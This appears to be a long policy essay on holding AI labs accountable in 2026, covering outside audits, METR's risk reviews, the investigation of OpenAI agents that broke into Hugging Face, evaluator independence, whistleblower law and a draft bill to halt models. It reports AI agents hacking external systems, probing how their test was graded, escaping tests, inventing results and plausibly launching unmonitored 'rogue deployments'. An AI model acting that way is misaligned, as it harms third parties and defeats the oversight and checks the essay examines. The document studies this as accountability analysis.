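More audits are coming under a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December. They set no date for the auditor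 to finish. A level 1 audit that only the directors read would seem to satisfy the accord.

### Reviewing a lab's argument

When Anthropic publishes a risk report, a reviewer can ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion. For a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and a draft of criticism by Anthropic's own staff, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees.

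METR's next reviews show how much a reviewer can add. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it found several of the supporting claims weak, and it was confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. It was sensible to count that evidence, but a company deciding whether to release a model doesn't have it yet.

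In May, METR (2026) reviewed another of Anthropic's arguments, that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion. The conclusion may still have been right, and METR's review was not binding, because Anthropic's policy lets the company judge the strength of its own arguments. But a customer who had read only Anthropic's report would have been too confident in the argument.

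The third case is more serious because it concerns what Anthropic told the public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes a review that METR published in November, after about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. METR read both the public and private versions of the August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration" in the company's progress, which no one could have established without seeing the private material.

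Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Readers know the public report understated the acceleration, but not exactly by how much.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

A reviewer who starts from a company's own argument may never ask about what the company left out. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR chose the questions itself and put them to four companies at once.

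According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' written reasoning, and non-public information such as how staff used the models. METR asked whether agents inside the companies had the ability and motive to cause harm, and whether anyone would stop them. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without people knowing.

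The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* adds that METR had recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by large developers' agents, such as escaping from a test, inventing results or going against what a user wanted. These cases are enough to show that the problem extends beyond one careless team, but not to estimate how often agents misbehave, which also depends on how much work the agents did and how many incidents nobody noticed.

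METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over what it wrote. Larkfield's safety team would have found this kind of exercise useful, since it examines models while staff are using them, even before release.

However, all four companies volunteered for the exercise, and a company with more to hide could have stayed out. The exercise also covered only a limited period. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates the first exercise to February and March and the second to August to October, so the Hugging Face incident fell between them.

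### The Hugging Face investigation

After agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate part of the incident. The conditions for outside scrutiny were unusually good because the harm was real, the company had admitted responsibility, and politicians and the press were paying attention.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in some detail:

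| | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| People | Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood |
| Time on site | Six days over three visits, from 29 July to 16 August; the original plan was two days |
| Interviews | Nine OpenAI researchers, in some depth |
| Questions | Seven, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later |
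| Payment | None, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Outside the scope | Earlier incidents, whether safeguards worked, how well OpenAI investigated, and its planned repairs |

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 records of what individual agents had done. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a fuller set, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators estimated that they ended up with a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

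Three investigators could not read 1,300 very long records in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. They caught Sol making mistakes and judging the agents in the records too charitably. They saw no sign that it was lying, but could not rule it out. Auditors at the higher levels of assurance will have far more to read and will face the same difficulty unless they have a model they can trust.

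### What the outside report added

OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on the same day, 26 August. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI covered the whole course of events and disclosed that it had taken about a week to learn that its agents were responsible for the attack. It conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

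METR and Redwood added that about 700 agents had taken part. The investigators found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test was marked, whereas most press reports had assumed that they wanted the answers. OpenAI also left out the exact instructions its staff had given the agents, which one of the investigators' seven questions covered.

The outsiders had thus examined the agents' conduct closely but had hardly examined the company's. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. The public had to rely on OpenAI's own account for the questions that matter most for accountability, such as why nobody at the company noticed for a week. If Larkfield hired investigators on these terms, they could explain in detail how the model behaved but could not ask why 300 engineers had access to it.

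OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside investigators' report, except a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators declared at the top of the report that OpenAI had made no redactions important to their conclusions, other than those they noted. Other evaluators should include a declaration like this, because readers can then tell whether the cuts matter without seeing them. But the declaration can't cover evidence that the investigators never had.

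They also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their judgement calls, though they stood by their conclusions. This shows how a company can influence an investigator without deleting anything from the report, because it can choose not to invite anyone next time.

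### The criticism of OpenAI's terms

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, asks why OpenAI limited the number of days investigators had, the scope of their work and their access to the main model. He cites Peter Wildeford, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation this way. Kahn wants a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence.

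Senator Richard Blumenthal accused OpenAI of dictating the terms. In a letter published in his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, he cited researchers who had since found signs that the activity was wider than OpenAI had disclosed. He asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators anything, and when it had told its board's Safety and Security Committee about the breaches. IAPP reports that a second senator, Josh Hawley, sent the company 16 questions.

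The investigators were much more positive, praising OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and calling the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views seem fair. OpenAI invited outsiders in while its own inquiry was still running, and gave them three times as many days as it had planned. But it also decided which questions they could answer, which the subject of an investigation should not do if there is an alternative.

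The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The Hugging Face investigators could not run the main model or analyse its training data, and how the behaviour arose in training was outside their scope. METR's proposal would need companies' agreement, whereas Kahn's regulator could act without it.

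### Evidence first or verification first?

A month after the investigation, one of the investigators argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the industry was asking evaluators to verify and audit companies' claims too early (Cotra, 2026). She thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. She wants companies and outside investigators to first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

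Cotra gives three reasons for labs to publish better information about safety. Competing labs learn about each other's safety methods mainly from publications, so better ones would help them agree on standards. Scientists outside the labs, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the discussion. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a lab to get away with hiring a friendly one. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence meant.

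Others would first build institutions to do the checking. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who also co-wrote the auditing paper, proposed in 2025 that a government license private bodies to set safety standards and audit any developer that volunteered. A developer that passed would gain some protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Private bodies could hire experts and revise their standards faster than a government agency, and the government could withdraw the licence of any body that ignored violations. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for the industry.

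Cotra argues against starting there because a standards body can't write a good standard for a risk nobody knows how to measure, so a verifier would be certifying that a company had met a poor one. If several verifiers competed for business, labs could also pick the most lenient. Ball's threat to withdraw licences would help with that only if the government could recognise lenient work, and to do so it would need the sort of evidence that Cotra wants published.

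But her argument is much stronger for some claims than for others. No auditor can yet verify a claim by Larkfield that its model is unlikely to sabotage anything important, so seeing the tests and the failures would help outsiders more. If Larkfield says it cut off its engineers' access to the model within a day, however, an auditor with the access logs could verify that immediately. Most claims in a response plan are of this second kind, so auditors can start on these plans while scientists are still debating how to measure the risk.

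Brundage and colleagues add that some evidence will never be public, because companies have good reasons to keep it confidential and most people would need an expert to interpret it. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited time will prevent full openness. Even the Hugging Face report, which she considers a good attempt, did not include the investigators' code or the prompts they gave Sol.

### Who pays the auditor

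In the early 2000s, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, use the case to warn against AI evaluators who depend on the labs for money. They also cite research that found such incentives systematically biased financial audits in management's favour.

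AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, will lead a team of evaluators who work inside Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, but Anthropic said that in the long term the money should come from a common pool or from governments.

The embedded evaluators should see much more than someone who visits for six days. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says they would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch training and talk to staff. In September, more than 100 researchers signed a public letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the labs and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears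 to fail the first condition, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

METR takes no payment from the companies for its evaluations, although it accepts access and free use of their models. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so an evaluator can evidently raise money from other sources. AFP reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, describes a related suspicion among Trump administration officials that many evaluators belong to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down.

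These critics worry that evaluators may be too close to one lab, or too hostile to all of them. Publishing the evidence would help with both worries, since a reader who distrusts METR could check its reasoning. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that evaluators disclose financial ties, wait before moving to or from a lab, and, at the third level of assurance, take payment from someone other than the company. They want a body to oversee auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

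### Who chooses, and who may publish

Labs generally choose their own evaluators. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the company's choice of reviewers for risk reports. This is a useful check, but the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance.

The labs have also tried to control what evaluators write. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, based on unnamed sources, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic's position appeared to have softened three days later.

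Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic will both pay for the evaluation and decide whether its results can be published. OpenAI said it seeks only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

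Labs have reason to worry about their secrets. An evaluator who moves between companies could carry valuable methods from one to another, and thieves may target the evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But two of the protections under discussion could weaken outside evaluation. If a Larkfield manager watches the evaluators, an engineer may be reluctant to tell them that nobody has checked the model's code. And if evaluators embedded at one lab can't work at another at the same time, it will be harder to compare companies as METR did in its Frontier Risk Report.

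### What staff can report

An evaluator has to know what to ask for, but a Larkfield engineer who was told on Friday that the model was off limits and saw colleagues still using it on Monday already knows that the company's statement is false.

California's SB 53 protects some employees who report problems at AI labs. A developer may not punish employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. It must tell its officers and directors about the reports at least every quarter, leaving out any director whom the report accuses.

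These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Larkfield's safety team would qualify, but most of the 300 engineers probably wouldn't, even though they are the ones who would see the model still running. They might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. That law would help if Larkfield had broken a promise in its published framework, but much less if the framework promised only "appropriate action".

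SB 53's list of recipients also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. The European Union's whistleblower directive goes further. It can protect someone who publicly discloses a breach of the EU's AI Act, for example when they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why the omission of evaluators matters. In October 2026, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that the company had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to working with outside evaluators. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators will learn less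 from interviews, whatever the reason for the firings.

Anthropic's procedure for reporting breaches of its policy lets staff bypass the Responsible Scaling Officer. In the policy's October 2024 version, Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

If Larkfield had copied this procedure, an engineer could complain without going through the people who had let the model run. But the procedure deals with breaches of the policy, and leaving the model with the engineers might not count as a breach under Anthropic's rules. Even if the company confirmed a breach that put safety at risk, it would be required to tell only its board. The engineer would then have to decide whether to take the matter to the Attorney General, perhaps without knowing whether the law would protect her.

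## What makes a lab answer for its decisions?

Suppose the engineer speaks up, and everyone learns that Larkfield promised to suspend internal use of its model within a day, announced that it had, and let the engineers keep using it for another two weeks. Larkfield could apologise and change nothing. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that at most labs an outsider can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. Like Bovens, they think accountability needs a consequence, such as a correction or a penalty.

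Sometimes publicity is consequence enough. Economists have measured its effects in other industries, with mixed results.

### Four industries that had to publish

A 1996 law requires American water suppliers to give their customers a yearly report on contaminants and any breaches of health standards. Suppliers serving more than 10,000 people had to mail it to every customer, while smaller ones could use cheaper methods such as a newspaper notice. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that mailing the reports cut the larger suppliers' violations by 30 to 44 per cent, and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent. Households can't switch to another water supplier, so the most likely explanation is that managers didn't want to send every customer bad news and deal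 with the calls that followed.

In 1998, after a television exposé of dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that revenue rose 5.7 per cent with an A and fell 1 per cent with a C, and estimated that the grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) disputed the estimate for hospital admissions. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, and illness later fell similarly in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. The grades probably did affect where people ate, but the best-known evidence that they prevented illness is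 no longer reliable.

Publicity harmed some heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania. In the early 1990s, both states began publishing death rates after bypass operations, by hospital and by surgeon. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues compared elderly patients in those states with patients elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. After publication, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before, which suggests surgeons were avoiding the sickest. Costs rose, and sicker heart patients had worse outcomes.

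Deaths after bypass surgery in New York fell by 41 per cent between 1989 and 1992, adjusted for how ill the patients were. That figure covers only people who had the operation, whereas Dranove and colleagues looked at everyone who had a heart attack, including people a surgeon might have turned away.

The fourth case comes from the same 1986 law that opened chemical emergency plans to the public. Under the Toxics Release Inventory, factories report their yearly releases of each listed chemical. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that the publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in June 1989 when the government published the first figures. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the 40 companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

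Reported releases fell by nearly half over the following decade, but factories estimate their own releases. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the air had not always improved as much as the reports indicated.

### Would publicity work on a response plan?

Publicity seems to work best when people can understand the facts at a glance and act on them, and when their actions hurt the company. A restaurant grade meets all these conditions. A safety framework doesn't meet the first, because a reader needs an afternoon to work out what it would have required of Larkfield.

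The closest thing AI has to a restaurant grade is a ranking by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* reports that seven experts graded nine companies in July 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got an A in any category. Unlike health inspectors, who can enter a kitchen, the experts relied on public data and whatever the companies sent them, and four companies didn't answer the survey. Labs also don't have to display their grades to customers.

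Larkfield's plan could produce a simple measure, such as the number of hours between finding a backdoor and suspending the model. The hospitals could act on that number by choosing another appointments program. Their patients couldn't switch, but neither could the water customers in Massachusetts. The news there seems to have mattered because it arrived at people's homes, so a short notice sent to every hospital might have more effect than a full account on page 140 of a system card.

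The example of surgeons refusing the sick, which Rosenbacke and colleagues also mention, shows why it matters which number a company publishes. If Larkfield had to publish how many backdoors it found, it could most easily improve the figure by looking less hard. The number of hours is safer to publish, although Larkfield could still shorten it by taking three weeks to call something a backdoor. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge a decision by how the company made it rather than how it turned out, asking whether the company disclosed the evidence, answered the warning in writing and left the critic alone.

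The last condition is that the company stands to lose something. A water manager risked complaints, and a polluter risked a fall in its share price. What a lab stands to lose depends on who is willing to impose a loss on it.

| Who | What they can make Larkfield do | How soon | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general | Hand over documents, pay penalties, change its conduct | Days for an emergency order, years for a judgment | Eight states sue OpenAI |
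| Private claimants | Pay damages, sometimes change its conduct | Years | Four advocacy groups sue five AI companies |
| Investors | Pay for losses that false statements caused | Minutes to sell shares, years to sue | Anthropic's record share sale goes ahead despite protests |
| Customers | Keep to the contract | Days to months | The Pentagon bans Anthropic |
| Staff | Nothing, but they can leave | The same day | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
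| Journalists and campaigners | Nothing, but they can embarrass it | Days | Anthropic promises to revise a leaked bill |
| Legislators | Testify and produce documents; later, obey new laws | Months to years | Democrats promise subpoenas |
| Voters | Nothing directly | The next election | The November midterms |

### Attorneys general and private suits

An attorney general can sue on the public's behalf before a thief uses one of Larkfield's backdoors. Apart from the fines for breaking a published framework, the obvious claim is that Larkfield deceived its customers when it announced it had suspended the model.

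Eight states made claims of this kind against OpenAI in October 2026, each in its own courts. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* describes consumer-protection and public-nuisance claims, mostly about harm to children and other vulnerable users. Idaho's attorney general, quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, argued that a false reputation for safety led people to rely on ChatGPT more, which raised OpenAI's revenue. This argument would suit Larkfield's case well because it links an untrue safety statement to money the company made at its customers' expense.

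Some of the states want much more than money. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that Arkansas asked the court to halt the testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. The states also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that improve themselves, unless it can show those models share human values. A judge who granted these requests would have to decide which safeguards are adequate with little law as a guide, so I expect narrower orders, such as one against further false statements.

 

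These suits also depend on elections. Democrats won the attorney general races in Iowa and Kansas, two of the states that had sued under Republicans (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new attorneys general can press the cases, settle them or drop them.

A hospital would find it harder to sue. Federal courts hear only people who have suffered a concrete injury, and the Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists. The court let 1,853 of them claim damages for the flags because the agency had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because no business had seen their flags. A hospital would be in a similar position if nobody had used the backdoor.

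The hospital has a better claim if it paid someone to remove the program. But Larkfield gave the program away, probably under a licence that disclaims liability. The patients may never learn that they were at risk.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* reports that four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November. The groups argue that the companies don't understand their systems or know how to control them, and quote the companies' own leaders on the dangers. Those quotations may help to show that the companies knew of the risk, but they don't show that the groups have been injured. State courts set their own rules on who may sue, but California lets private claimants use its Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property.

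### False statements to investors

If Larkfield's shares trade on a stock exchange, its shareholders can sue over false safety statements. SolarWinds' shareholders brought such a suit after Russian spies put a backdoor into a 2020 update of Orion, the company's network management program. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and SolarWinds agreed to pay its shareholders $26 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also sued the company in 2023. In 2024 a judge threw out most of that case, including the claims about general boasts, but let the SEC pursue a claim about a statement on the company's website describing its passwords and access controls. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

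By the same reasoning, Larkfield would run little legal risk by writing that it takes safety seriously, but a court can test a statement such as "We suspended the model within a day."

Staying silent can also cost a company money. In March 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data, and it told nobody until *The Wall Street Journal* reported it in October. An appeals court later held that a company can mislead investors by warning that a security failure might happen when it already has. Google's parent, Alphabet, settled for $350 million in 2024. Larkfield would similarly risk misleading investors if it told them its models "might" plant a backdoor after it had already found eleven.

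But securities law protects the people who buy shares. Larkfield could describe the backdoors fully in its prospectus, leave the engineers at work and owe its investors nothing. If it did lie, the damages would go to shareholders several years later, and the hospitals would get none.

Investors can sell much faster than they can sue, but they will sell only if they expect the conduct to cost the company money, and sometimes they may expect it to make money. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Critics fear this process because it could move faster than people can check it.

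Shareholders can usually also replace the board, but they have less power to do so at Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board even now that the company is listed, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains. This makes it harder for investors to remove a board, whether they think it is too cautious or too careless.

### Customers and staff

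A bank that buys Larkfield's model can write Larkfield's promise to suspend the model into the contract, then cancel if Larkfield breaks that promise. But large customers don't always want more caution. The Pentagon banned Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over the company's restrictions on military use of its models. A lab that watched this would have learned that it can lose a very large customer by setting strict rules.

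Staff may have more power over a lab than anyone else outside the boardroom. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back as chief executive within five days. No regulator has changed a lab's decision that quickly. However, the staff used their power to overrule the board, whose job was to hold the chief executive to account, so they won't necessarily side with the public.

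Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he accused both companies of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety. Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

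Days later, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Coxon. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) suggests that the companies also saw his post as a chance to appear cautious before selling shares. The access they offered is worth having, but Coxon had asked for a pause.

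At Larkfield, a threat to resign would probably work best coming from the people who build the models. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, argues that labs fear their staff will decide they work for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. The safety team has the best reasons to object, but a chief executive who finds the team a nuisance might not mind losing it.

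### Legislators and voters

Congress can force Larkfield's chief executive to testify under oath and produce the test records, which no journalist or customer can do. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, and that Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas they would issue. The new majority doesn't take over until January 2027, so a committee is of little use to anyone who wants the engineers to stop this week. A hearing could still establish who knew what, and a later law could require every lab to do what Larkfield promised and failed to do.

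In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice of candidate. That gives politicians a reason to act but not much guidance on what to do, because voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about backdoors would both have said yes.

### Who can stop a model?

Most of these penalties come after Larkfield has done what it wanted. Someone with the power to order Larkfield to take the model away from its engineers could intervene sooner.

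The US government has already stopped a lab's models once, using export controls. Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July, a day after the government lifted the controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government acted quickly, but the law it used is meant to keep technology from foreigners and has no test for whether a model is safe enough for a company's own engineers in California to use. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this power too mainly covers models on the market.

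Courts are the other existing way to hold a lab accountable. A state judge can order a company to stop doing something dangerous while a case continues, but the state would first have to learn of the danger and persuade the judge that it was urgent.

A draft federal bill would let courts halt AI models, a power meant specifically to make labs answer for their decisions. Politico published the draft on 16 October and reported that Anthropic had been showing it to members of Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the 37-page draft never names Anthropic, was last edited on 29 September and has an empty findings section. But *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (CNA) reports that a company spokesperson told Reuters the bill represented Anthropic's own published proposals.

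Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary would have to approve a detailed case against the model and take it to a single federal court in Washington. The table shows how the main conditions apply to Larkfield.

| What the government must show or the court must weigh | How it would go against Larkfield |
|---|---|
| An imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | Badly, since nobody has checked the engineers' code and so nobody knows whether it contains a backdoor |
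| The risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control | Probably well, since a backdoor lets attackers in |
| A specific account of how the model could cause the harm, and when | Badly, for the same reason as the first |
| Nothing less restrictive would work | Uncertain, since Larkfield would offer to review every change by hand |
| The harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public | Larkfield would describe delayed products and idle engineers |

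The court would decide each of these questions without deferring to the government or to the outside evaluators. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. If Larkfield didn't look at the code during that time, the government might return to court knowing no more than before.

The draft would let the court halt a model that only staff use, a power badly needed in Larkfield's case. It would also require labs to report when a model breaks out of its test environment and gets into other people's systems.

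### What the draft would take from the states

Under the leaked draft, states would lose their power to require safety disclosures, outside evaluations and incident reports, so most of the new laws in California, New York and Illinois would be overridden. The draft also lists the power to suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, by statute or court order. Wiblin notes that the text never connects this item to the clause that overrides state law, so states would keep the power if Congress passed the draft as written. He finds it hard to see why the item is there unless someone meant to take the power away.

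If so, California's officials could learn that a model in San Francisco posed an imminent danger and have to hope that the Commerce Secretary would act. The draft also bars other federal agencies from stepping in.

### The criticism and Anthropic's reply

Critics soon compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's version makes a model much harder to block and sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom Hashim quotes, objects that the court must consider the harm an order would do but not the harm of refusing one. This seems to be the draft's worst fault. A 5 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people amounts to 500 deaths on average, ten times the draft's threshold, yet a judge could refuse an order because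 no harm was imminent and the developer would lose a great deal of money.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI viewed Anthropic's leaked draft bill more favorably. In remarks collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading labs had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in key ways. He also saw why someone who cared about safety might limit the power to shut models down, since a president who disliked a company could easily abuse it. Anthropic has grounds for this fear after the Pentagon's ban and the suspension in June.

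Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic responded within days, calling its draft bill's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promising to rewrite it. The longest reply, quoted at length in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, came from Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut a model down. He said the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He wanted the bar for blocking models to be high enough to prevent abuse but not so high that nobody ever used the power, which he compared to emergency orders over dangerous workplaces.

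The comparison counts against the draft. As thezvi points out, a court can issue a temporary order against a dangerous workplace before the employer is notified. A similar rule for AI would let a judge stop Larkfield's model on Monday and hear the company's side later that week. The government would still need a judge to agree, and a company it targeted out of spite would soon get a hearing. Wiblin suggests a further safeguard of letting state attorneys general petition the same court so that the public does not depend on one official in Washington, and neither change would require Anthropic to trust the president.

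Wiblin reports that Amodei conceded Anthropic could have handled the matter better but treated it as a communication problem. From what Anthropic has described of the promised revisions, it isn't clear that they would let states halt a model themselves.

Congress may now take a different approach. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, proposed that federal law set only a minimum, so that states could keep stricter rules (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A day earlier, California had published recommendations for AI safety laws, including ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

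### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, launched the most prominent campaign of the autumn on 18 November, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public, while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

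More than 80 people signed at first, and over 1,000 did later. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Some signatories want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up.

The accusation about pledges is partly fair. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it announced the change and published its reasons, so "quietly" describes the lobbying better than the pledges. The claim that the company is not safe is harder to assess because the statement gives no criteria for a safe company. Anthropic's C+ was the highest grade among the nine companies, but that doesn't establish that it is safe.

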